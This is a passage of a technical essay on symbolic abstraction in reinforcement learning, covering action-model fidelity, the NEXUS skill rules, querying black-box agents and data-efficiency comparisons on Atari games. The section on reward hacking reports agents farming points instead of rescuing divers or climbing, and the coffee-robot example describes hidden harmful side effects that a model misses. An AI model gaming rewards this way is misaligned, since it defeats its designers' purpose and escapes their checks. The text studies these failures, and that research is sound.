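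The robot's action models in Konidaris and colleagues' work made sense to people who had seen pictures of the learned, numbered symbols, so Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) go too far when they write in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* that these symbols "are not interpretable". But a person who names a symbol from its pictures may choose a name that fits the pictures and not other states. To test a name, one could show people new states, ask them whether the named condition holds, and compare their answers with the labelling function F.

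### Measuring fidelity

For an option o with one expected outcome, the fidelity of its action model is the share of correct predictions:

fidelity(o) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[F(sᵢ′) = (F(sᵢ) − eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺].

Here sᵢ and sᵢ′ are the states before and after run i, and n is the number of runs. The term 1[…] is 1 if the prediction matches the observed symbols and 0 otherwise. If 93 of 100 predictions are right, the fidelity is 0.93.

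The runs should be ones the agent did not use to learn the model, and they should start in the kinds of states the reader cares about. It takes many runs to rule out rare errors. A model that is wrong on 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a mistake.

This measure covers only runs that start where the preconditions hold, so it misses preconditions that are too strict. With SORL's copied preconditions, for example, every prediction could be right, yet a reader would wrongly conclude that a player who has the key cannot walk from the middle ladder to the right ladder. An evaluator should also try the option in states where the model rules it out. People also need to check the labels, because F supplies them for both sides of the comparison.

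Some skills have several possible outcomes. In an example by Verma and colleagues, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds with probability 0.7, loses its charge with probability 0.2, and changes nothing with probability 0.1. They measure the error of such a model by the average difference between true and predicted probabilities over a set D of observed transitions:

δ = (1/|D|) · Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c)|,

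where c is the skill. A perfect model has δ = 0. A model that always predicts success has an expected error of

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.26.

One of the compared methods did not produce a single probability for each outcome, so the comparison used a simpler score, which draws one outcome from the model for each observed transition and counts the mismatches. This score can rank models in the wrong order. For the café robot, a perfect model would mismatch 46% of the time, because two independent draws agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The model that always predicts success would score better, with mismatches only 30% of the time.

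Even an accurate model can be too long to read. SORL learned eleven action models for one room, while Sartor and colleagues' agent had 716 for a medium-sized maze. At one minute each, the 716 models would take about 12 hours to read, and the reader would still have to work out how they combine into plans.

### Two robots that deliver coffee

Suppose two robots carry coffee from a kitchen to an office, where a vase stands in the shortest path. The careful robot walks around it, and the careless robot knocks it over every time. Their vocabulary covers only the robot's location and the coffee, so both robots learn the same action model:

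```
(:action deliver-coffee
  :precondition (and (in-kitchen) (has-coffee))
  :effect (and (in-office) (delivered)
               (not (in-kitchen)) (not (has-coffee))))
```

The model has a fidelity of 100% for both robots. It is short, and its symbols mean what their names suggest. But it doesn't show which robot breaks the vase.

More data would not help, because an action model depends only on the symbols before and after each run, and F returns the same symbols whether the vase is whole or broken. If the agent also recorded a penalty for each step, the careless robot would even look better because its route is shorter.

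Verma and colleagues prove a related result about their learning algorithm. If the vocabulary contains only some of the predicates needed to describe a skill, every precondition and effect in the learned model is correct, but some may be missing. They can guarantee a complete model only if the vocabulary contains all the necessary predicates.

The STRIPS convention that facts not listed in an action's effects stay the same makes such gaps easy to overlook. The convention applies only to facts that have symbols, but a reader could take it to mean that the vase will survive.

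A predicate *vase-intact* would distinguish the two robots, since the careless one's model would include the effect *(not (vase-intact))*. However, someone has to think of adding that predicate, and another robot might cause different damage, such as scratching the floor. If the state is a list of variables, a program could help by reporting every variable that an option changes but no symbol describes. Konidaris and colleagues' method already finds the variables that each option changes. This check would be much harder with camera images, where almost every pixel changes when the robot moves.

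Even a complete vocabulary can miss what happens during an option. A robot might leave a fridge open for ten minutes and close it just before the option ends. The symbols at the start and end would be the same as for a robot that never touched the fridge. To detect this, the agent would have to record the symbols throughout the option.

### Readable rules over neural skills

NEXUS, the October 2026 system by Emunds and colleagues, has readable rules for choosing skills but no action models. One of its games is *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, rescues divers, and has to surface for air. NEXUS has three skills for this game, and the symbolic version chooses among them as follows:

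1. Surface if oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers.
2. Otherwise, fight if an enemy is close.
3. Otherwise, rescue a diver if one is available.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The three versions of NEXUS differ in their meta-policy:

- In the neural version, a network chooses the skill that it expects to lead to the highest score.
- In the symbolic version, fixed rules choose the skill.
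- In the neuro-symbolic version, rules determine which skills are allowed, and a network chooses among those.

The meta-policy chooses a skill at every step, so skills have no termination conditions. Each skill has its own reward, but all of them learn from the same gameplay, so the rescue skill can learn from steps that the fighting skill controlled.

GPT-4o, a language model, proposed the skills, most of their rewards and the rules from a game description and a list of available variables. People then changed these substantially. For *Seaquest*, they reduced four skills to three, set the distance at which an enemy counts as close, and reordered the rules. GPT-4o had suggested rewarding the agent for surfacing with six divers or with little oxygen, but the final version rewards it for refilling its oxygen. People also wrote all the rewards for Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft,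 and derived the neuro-symbolic rules by hand.

The rules of a symbolic policy show which skill is active and which condition triggered it, but not what effects the skill will have. The skill's reward function shows what it was supposed to learn, but it may not have learned it. An action model describes a skill's effects but not when the agent will choose it.

The neuro-symbolic version is harder to read because its rules often leave the choice of skill to the network. In *Seaquest*, the rescue skill was active in about 20% of all steps and 30% of the steps in which the rules allowed it, so the rules allowed it in about two-thirds of all steps. Since fighting is always allowed, the network had to choose between skills in at least those steps. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choices with random ones, performance dropped in both *Seaquest* and *Kangaroo*, another Atari game.

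They also compared the length of the rules with those of NUDGE, an earlier system whose rules choose individual actions such as "up" or "fire":

| *Seaquest* policy | Rules | Conditions in total | Average checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.6 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

These numbers exaggerate the improvement. NUDGE's rules also control the submarine's movements, which NEXUS leaves to neural networks. NEXUS has the simpler top level, but much of the complexity has moved into these networks, which nobody can read. The calculation for NUDGE also assumes that the program checks every condition of a failed rule, although it could stop at the first false one. If the first condition were always the false one, NUDGE's average would be about 10.4 checks.

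### Reward hacking and altered games

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that misses the purpose of the task. In *Seaquest*, agents without special skills tend to keep shooting enemies for points and neglect the divers. In *Kangaroo*, where a mother has to climb several platforms to rescue her child, they tend to fight monkeys instead of climbing.

Emunds and colleagues therefore measured both the score and progress towards the goals in the game manuals. They trained each agent with six random seeds, using 200 million frames for each Atari game and a billion for Crafter. They then tested the agents on easier versions of the games, unseen in training. For the two Atari games, they removed all threats.

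Two of the comparison agents were PPO and PQN, a version of deep Q-learning that plays many copies of a game in parallel. Another was BlendRL, which combines hand-written rules for individual actions with a neural policy. These are the averages:

| Agent | *Seaquest*: divers | Without threats | *Kangaroo*: level completion | Without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
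| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

All three versions of NEXUS made more progress than PPO and PQN, but the readable rules explain only part of this. The neural version has no such rules and still collected almost twice as many divers as PQN, probably because one of its skills was trained with a reward for collecting them. The designers took that goal from the manual.

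The skill rewards alone were not enough. When Emunds and colleagues gave PQN the same rewards without separate skills, it learned some of the behaviours but could not coordinate them, and it performed poorly overall.

The rules made the biggest difference in *Seaquest* without threats. The symbolic version collected 41 divers and scored about 9,400 points, while the neural version, PPO and PQN all scored zero. When no enemies are nearby, the rules send the submarine to the divers. Results varied considerably between seeds, but that variation is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

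In *Kangaroo*, the rules have the agent deal with nearby threats, collect nearby fruit, and otherwise climb. When the threats were removed, level completion for the symbolic version fell from 84% to 52%, although someone who had read the rules would expect the game to become easier. Emunds and colleagues describe the drops in *Kangaroo* as small, which does not fit this result. The rules were the same with and without threats, so the cause is probably how the neural skills react to a screen without them. A reader who knows exactly which skill the agent will choose, and why, can therefore still misjudge how well it will perform.

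BlendRL did better than NEXUS on all four measures, although its results varied a lot. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to BlendRL's extensive hand-written logic, which takes more work to produce than the NEXUS rules.

In Crafter, NEXUS learned all five of its skills, while PQN concentrated on some of them. With the need to drink removed, all three versions of NEXUS did as well as before or better.

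NEXUS is a favourable case for readability because people or a language model named its conditions, and the game supplied the positions of all objects. The experiments show that a few rules can direct neural skills and sometimes make an agent more robust. They provide no evidence that symbols learned from interaction would be equally readable. They also don't measure the fidelity of action models, because NEXUS doesn't predict the effects of its skills. The result in *Kangaroo* is still relevant to learned symbols, since agents such as SORL also rely on neural skills.

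### Questioning a finished agent

A program outside the agent can also learn a readable model. The one in *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) learns action models by giving a finished agent instructions and observing the results. The user supplies the predicates and a test for each one, while the agent supplies the names of its actions and carries out the instructions in a simulator.

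Each predicate can appear in an action's preconditions as true, as false or not at all, and likewise in its effects. Two of the nine combinations are redundant, which leaves seven. With only five propositions and two actions, the program already has 7¹⁰ ≈ 280 million possible models to choose from.

The program doesn't test these one by one. It starts with an almost empty model and adds one detail at a time:

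1. It creates two candidate models that differ in a single detail, such as whether a parcel is still at the depot after the agent loads it into a truck.
2. A planner looks for a starting state and a sequence of actions for which the two candidates predict different results.
3. The agent carries out the sequence.
4. The program discards any candidate that made a wrong prediction, along with all the more detailed models that contain the same mistake.

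If the agent cannot carry out the sequence, the program may not have found every precondition yet. It then looks for a state in which the failed action works and tests the extra facts in that state one by one.

In ten standard planning domains, the program needed between 17 and 535 queries. The card game Freecell, which has about 2,000 details to decide, needed the most. The program also found the correct models for two small games in which it received only images, after Verma and colleagues had written an image classifier for each predicate. By contrast, FAMA, which learned from randomly generated action sequences, sometimes added false preconditions. Its accuracy kept rising and falling, so it was hard to know when to stop.

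QACE, a 2023 method, extends this approach to actions with random outcomes. It has the agent follow a short policy five times, records the different outcomes, and estimates their probabilities from their frequencies. Verma and colleagues tested it on five simulated agents, including the café robot. The final models had almost no error, even in test problems with more objects than the single training problem. In the four domains where a comparison was possible, QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that one version of GLIB, an earlier method, took to reach its best accuracy.

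Both programs need a list of the agent's actions, but individual actions may be too detailed to be useful. For example, describing what each of five keys does reveals little about what a game-playing agent can achieve. The 2021 method by Verma and colleagues looks for larger capabilities instead. It gives the agent random tasks, translates the states along the way into the user's predicates, and treats each change in the predicates as a possible capability, much as SORL does with its action models. It then replaces particular objects with slots and tests each capability by asking the agent to get from one state to another.

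In one of the games, based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the program found a capability that applies when the player is next to a living monster and ends with the monster defeated and its cell empty. A person can recognise this as "defeat the monster" without knowing which keys the player presses.

The method's guarantees assume that the agent can get between any two low-level states with the same symbols. The coffee robots violate this assumption because the symbols don't distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, and neither robot can repair the vase. The guarantees can therefore fail when a side effect is permanent and no symbol represents it.

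This method is also hard to use on agents trained by reinforcement learning because it needs an agent that will try to reach any state on request, and many trained policies pursue only the goal they were trained for. Even the hand-written policies in the experiments failed many of these requests because the requested states were not on their usual routes. Options with clear subgoals would be easier to test.

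The most recent of these methods targets large pretrained models. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of actions by random sampling, to design the test tasks. The method produces a PDDL-style model of when each capability works and how likely its outcomes are.

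### Tests with readers

Counting a model's rules or conditions doesn't show whether people understand it, so Verma and colleagues tested their capability descriptions on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. They explained the rules of the *Zelda* game to all participants. One group then read descriptions of the keys, and the other read descriptions of six capabilities.

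Each of the five questions showed the game at two moments and asked how the player could get from the first to the second. The researchers excluded people who failed a simple attention check, which left 41 people in the key group and 43 in the capability group. The capability group answered more accurately and was significantly faster on all five questions.

The 43 people in the capability group had also matched each description with one of eight short summaries. Everyone chose the correct summary for four of the six capabilities, 91% did for "go next to the door", and 84% did for "pick up the key".

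The study is good evidence that people can read such descriptions. But the comparison with keys favored the capability group, whose answers had far fewer steps than the long series of single moves needed in keys. Comparing capabilities with a video of the agent, or with a short description written by a person, would have been a harder test. The study also did not test symbols or skills that an agent had learned, because people supplied the predicates and the agents used hand-written policies or ordinary search.

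The participants had to work out how the agent could reach a state, not predict what it would do on its own. The two can differ, because a policy may be able to rescue divers and still spend the whole game shooting.

SORL and CHiRP offer less direct evidence of interpretability. SORL's action models and CHiRP's variable ranges are readable, but neither was tested with readers. Emunds and colleagues used the length of the NEXUS rules in place of such a test and left a user study to future work.

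A useful study of learned models would ask people to predict the agent's next skill and its result, then compare their answers with what the agent does. It could also show them the model of the coffee robots, ask whether the robot will damage anything on the way, and count how many notice that the model doesn't contain this information.

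## Whether symbolic abstraction reduces the data an agent needs

A symbolic model that lets an agent learn from fewer interactions can be worth learning even if nobody reads it. SORL reached 400 points in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than half the steps taken by the methods it was compared with. But it also used options, a planner and a hand-made labelling function, any of which could explain the difference.

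### How symbols could save data

Symbols could shorten the chain of decisions, give exploration a target, and help the agent reuse skills it has already trained.

The length of the chain matters because Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the estimated value of the next state, so errors build up along the chain. Park, Frans and colleagues studied this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), using simulated robots that learned from up to a billion recorded steps. The recordings were fixed, so exploration played no part. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all four tasks, and all of the methods failed completely at a task that involved moving eight cubes. Methods that shorten the chain, for example by learning from the rewards of several steps at once, did much better.

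In a simpler test, the agent had to learn the right action for each of up to 4,096 consecutive positions in a combination lock. Updates that each span 64 steps can cover the longest lock in 64 updates instead of 4,096. As the locks grew longer, the agent with these updates, which don't require symbols, lost performance more slowly than the one with single-step updates.

Symbols help with exploration by defining changes in the environment that the agent can practise making before it earns any reward. When the agent reuses a skill across several tasks, or several steps of one plan, it needs less training data for each use.

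### A goal 60 steps away

Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024), in *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, propose two measures of difficulty for tasks without randomness in which only reaching the goal pays:

learning difficulty = |A| · d

exploration difficulty = −log q

Here |A| is the number of choices at each step, d is the length of the shortest solution, and q is the probability that random choices reach the goal. Both measures are averages over the possible starting states. In four small environments, including a 2 × 2 Rubik's cube, a combination of the two measures predicted fairly well how much data four learning algorithms needed.

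Suppose that an agent has four ordinary actions, its goal is 60 steps away, and only one sequence of actions leads there. Six options of ten steps each would cover the route:

| Problem | Learning difficulty | Random attempts needed (1/q) |
|---|---|---|
| whole task, ordinary actions only | 4 × 60 = 240 | 4⁶⁰ ≈ 10³⁶ |
| learning one option | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4¹⁰ ≈ 1 million |
| whole task, with six finished options added | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10⁶ = 1 million |

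The finished options make learning four times easier, but their larger effect is to make an otherwise infeasible search feasible. Li and colleagues also conclude that skills help exploration more than they help an agent learn from data it already has.

However, the agent first has to learn the options. Six options at 40 each come to 240, as much as the whole task. Adding 60 for choosing among them gives 300, so on a single task the options make learning harder. If a second task needs the same options in a different order, it adds only 60, for a total of 360 instead of 480. (This treats the scores as amounts of data and ignores the fact that an option may have to deal with fewer states than the whole task.)

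If a new task needs none of the six options, including them raises the learning difficulty from 240 to 600, because the agent has ten choices at each of 60 steps. Li and colleagues prove that in some environments, adding fixed sequences of actions makes exploration or learning harder.

The options can reduce exploration on the first task, since finding all six takes about six million short attempts instead of 10³⁶ long ones. But the agent needs a signal that it has reached the end of an option, such as a change in the symbols or a learned measure of novelty. Once the agent has an action model for each option, a planner can compute the right sequence, so the agent doesn't need the last million attempts.

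### What a fair comparison must count

A claim about data efficiency depends on what goes into the count. At least four things matter:

- *The interactions used to train the skills.* All agents also need the same unit. In the Treasure Game, Konidaris and colleagues' agent learned its symbols from 4,000 option runs. A full solution of 42 options takes about 3,800 elementary moves, or 90 per option, so 4,000 runs could amount to some 360,000 moves.
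- *The data behind any pretrained model.* A language model may have read a guide to the game.
- *The human effort in designing symbols.* Yao and colleagues use a language model to label skills in Office World, but their prompt explains each of the four symbols and lists the labels the model may use. They also keep SORL's hand-made labelling function.
- *The information the rivals receive.* If one agent gets a symbol for holding the key and another has to work this out from the screen, the comparison partly measures the value of the symbol.

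There is no sensible way to convert a week of design work into game steps, so it is better to report such help separately or give it to every agent in the comparison.

| System | Does the count include skill training? | Help outside the count | What the rivals received |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORL | yes | propositions and labelling function | SDRL had symbols and hand-written action models; h-DQN had objects as goals |
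| Skills-to-symbols | no, people wrote the skills | skills and, in the games, state variables | no comparison with learning without symbols |
| CHiRP | yes | state variables | CAT+RL built the same kind of tree |
| SkillWrapper | no, people supplied the skills | GPT-5, object types, success signals | the same ready-made skills |
| SCALAR | yes | language model, game manual, symbolic game description | the same game description |

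SCALAR and CHiRP have the fairest comparisons in this table, but SCALAR's baselines did not have a language model with access to the manual, and CHiRP's closest baseline had neither options nor a planner.

### Hierarchy without symbols

Even in a fair comparison, a gain attributed to the symbols may come from the options, or from something simpler, such as replaying experience. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) tested options in a small grid with four rooms. After 20 episodes, one agent received options for reaching the doorways and learned their policies by replaying its stored experience. Another agent replayed the same amount of experience without creating any options, and it improved just as much. An agent that had to learn the options and the task at the same time did much worse than plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues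 attribute this to poor exploration at the start rather than to the options changing as the agent learned them.

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) found a larger benefit in harder tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze or push blocks. Two-level agents did well, while ordinary agents made hardly any progress. Nachum and colleagues then trained an ordinary agent on the data that a two-level agent had collected. This "shadow" agent did about as well as the two-level agent in three of the four tasks, as long as it learned from the rewards of several steps at once. Most of the benefit therefore came from better exploration. Ordinary agents could also compete when they explored in a similar way, for instance by keeping to one direction for a while.

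The two studies show that an agent with symbols and options can outperform an ordinary agent for reasons unrelated to symbols. They don't show that symbols are useless, because neither study used a symbolic model.

### Wayfarer's options from pixels

Wayfarer (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) is the strongest rival to symbolic methods because it needs neither symbols nor a pretrained model. The agent trains three networks at the same time.

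The first network learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent plays. In a building with two rooms and one door, such a feature might be low in one room and high in the other, since the agent rarely passes through the door. The network must also predict the agent's action from two screens, which favours features the agent controls over things like passing cars or a countdown.

The second network learns two options for each of five features, one that raises the feature and one that lowers it. The third network chooses among these ten options and the 18 joystick actions to earn points. An option has a 20% chance of stopping after each decision, so it lasts five decisions on average. A route of 70 decisions, such as the one to the first key, would take about 14 options of average length. Lintunen and Machado mention only a "handful" of options for this route, so those options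 probably ran longer than average.

Each agent trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million decisions in Wayfarer's case. Rainbow and IQN are advanced versions of deep Q-learning, while DreamerV3 learns a neural model of the game and practises inside it. The scores are averages over the middle half of the runs:

| Game | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 | IQN | Rainbow | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 4,327 | 1,998 | 0 | 0 | 4,753 |
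| *Private Eye* | 38,750 | 28,539 | 171 | 100 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,623 | 0 | 472 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Beam Rider* | 5,086 | 34,682 | 18,891 | 17,023 | 16,927 |

Wayfarer did much better than Rainbow and IQN in the three games that are hard to explore, even though those two agents had somewhat easier conditions, such as information about remaining lives. It came last in *Beam Rider*, a shooting game. No agent got a positive score in *Pitfall!*.

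Options gave Wayfarer a 2.5-fold gain in median score over a version without them, but the median is the most favorable measure. Options raised the average over the middle half of the results by 44% and the plain average by only 21%. Another version, which used options only for exploration and did not learn what each one was worth, did about as well as Wayfarer in the games that are hardest to explore but worse overall. This fits the result of Nachum and colleagues, though learning the value of options seems to help as well.

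In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent tends to prefer options when it has just discovered a room, then shifts to ordinary actions as it learns the room. Options therefore serve partly to help the agent early on, and it needs them less as it learns.

### The highest scores without a hierarchy

The best result for a non-hierarchical agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* is far higher. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, a program called GowU explores by running many copies of the game. Each copy repeats a random action for a short stretch, with occasional random changes. When the player dies in one copy, the program resets that copy to the state of the surviving copy with the most points or, in a tie, the one in the most novel state.

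A neural network then learns from the best runs. It starts near the end of a run and practises from earlier and earlier points until it can play from the beginning. The finished policies averaged 196,312 points, and the best set of runs led to 263,111. Go-Explore, an earlier program that also returns to saved states, reached 43,791. Among the agents in the comparison that can't reload the game, the best scored about 14,500.

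GowU's average score is about 45 times Wayfarer's, so an agent needs neither symbols nor options to play this game extremely well. But GowU used much more data. Each policy learned from ten exploration runs of 400 million frames each, and those four billion frames are 20 times Wayfarer's total. Training the policy then took far more frames than the exploration. The method also depends on reloading saved states.

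### AgentOWL's options and world model

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest existing test of the symbolic model itself. Its agent, AgentOWL, receives a list of goals, such as touching a certain platform or the key, and learns an option for each. An option is a neural network that can choose joystick moves or previously learned options.

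The abstract state records which goals are currently met, and a world model predicts how each option will change this record. The model consists of short programs, weighted by how well they fit the data. A language model writes possible preconditions for each option. As in STRIPS, the default assumption is that an option changes its own goal and little else, but here the data can override it.

To reach a new goal, AgentOWL first practises inside the world model, where an attempt lasts at most four steps. It then tries the resulting policy in the game and gradually switches to a second policy that learns only from the game. If the existing options don't get it to the goal, the language model suggests an intermediate goal.

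In *Montezuma's Revenge*, AgentOWL mastered all 18 goals within a million steps in each of three runs. Mastery meant succeeding in more than half of the last 100 attempts. The three comparison agents were Rainbow, a version of it with one network for all goals, and a hierarchical version. All three were still stuck at 13 goals after five million steps. In some other environments, however, the agents without a hierarchy were ahead early in training.

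This comparison is fairly good by the standards above. All agents received the positions of objects instead of raw images and began with a rough estimate of value based on the distance to the goal. The step count leaves out some help, including the language model and the order of the goals, which people had arranged from easy to hard. With a random order, AgentOWL mastered 16.7 goals on average after five million steps, more than the other agents did with the easy-to-hard order. It did just as well with a small language model that runs on a home computer.

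AgentOWL's world model and its suggested stepping stones probably both contributed to the gap of five goals between it and the hierarchical comparison agent. The comparison agent could use earlier options but had no world model and, apparently, no suggested stepping stones. AgentOWL generally did worse when Piriyakulkij and colleagues removed the stepping stones.

The world model also makes reuse easier. In *Private Eye*, Piriyakulkij and colleagues moved the player to a new starting point and gave AgentOWL an option for returning to the original one. AgentOWL then reached all three test goals in every one of 100 attempts without further training. Rainbow, using one network for all goals, never reached any of them, though it did not have the extra option.

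AgentOWL uses more computation to reduce the number of interactions it needs, which is worthwhile only if game steps or robot time are harder to get than computation. Klissarov and colleagues treat this as a general trade-off among performance, data and computation.

### When the best plan is not the best policy

An agent that uses less data may also learn a worse solution. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for a delivery and loses one point per metre. The office lies 10 metres east and 10 metres north, across an open hall. The robot has one option that goes to the eastern wall and another that follows the wall north. The best plan with these options covers 20 metres and earns 80 points, but a straight line would cover about 14 metres and earn about 86. More data will not close this gap while the robot can use only these two options.

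Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise methods that discover options without considering how a planner will use them. In this example, a method that rewarded the robot only for reaching the wall would never detect the six points lost on the detour.

A poor choice of symbols can do more damage. Suppose the robot can deliver only if its battery is at least half full, as it is at the start of half the episodes, and charging loses five points. If we ignore travel penalties, a robot that always charges first earns 95 points on average. If no symbol represents the battery, charging doesn't change the symbolic state, so SORL would not create an action model for it and the planner could not include it in a plan. The best remaining plan is to attempt the delivery straight away, which earns 50 points on average no matter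 how much data the robot collects.

*Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that planning in a simplified space loses nothing if the simplification preserves the rewards and the effects of actions. The battery example doesn't meet this condition, because the same symbolic state includes cases where delivery works and others where it doesn't.

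Letting the agent fall back on ordinary actions is one safeguard against errors in its model, though it gives the agent more choices to consider. Wayfarer can choose ordinary actions at any time. AgentOWL ends up with a policy learned from the game itself, so an error in its world model need not limit it permanently. An agent that can act only through its planner lacks this safeguard.

### An experiment that would settle the question

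To find out what the symbolic model contributes, researchers would have to hold everything else constant. They could train one set of options, freeze it, and give it to three agents along with the same labelling function:

- a planning agent, which learns action models and plans with them;
- a network agent, which feeds the same symbols into a neural meta-policy;
- a neural-model agent, which learns to predict the effects of options with a network and plans with that.

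The neural-model agent is necessary because a planner might do well simply by having a model, symbolic or not. All three agents should be able to replay their data without limit, since replay alone explained the gain in the experiment by Jong and colleagues.

The test would have two stages. In the first, all agents would learn from the same recorded option runs, much as Nachum and colleagues did with their shadow agent. In the second, each agent would start again and collect its own data. The test would measure how many interactions an agent needs to reach, say, 90% success on a series of new goals.

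| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| the planning agent wins with the same recordings | symbolic action models get more out of the same data |
| the planning agent wins only when it collects its own data | the symbolic model improves exploration |
| the neural-model agent does as well as the planning agent | planning helps, but the model need not be symbolic |
| all three do equally well | the action models add nothing beyond the shared options and symbols |

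The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* would be too easy a test of whether symbolic abstraction reduces the data an agent needs. With seven options and a six-step plan, even a simple network might soon find the right order. The test needs longer plans and many goals, so that learning a separate choice for every situation requires a lot of data. It should also include some goals for which the symbols leave out something important, to measure how much harm a wrong abstraction does.
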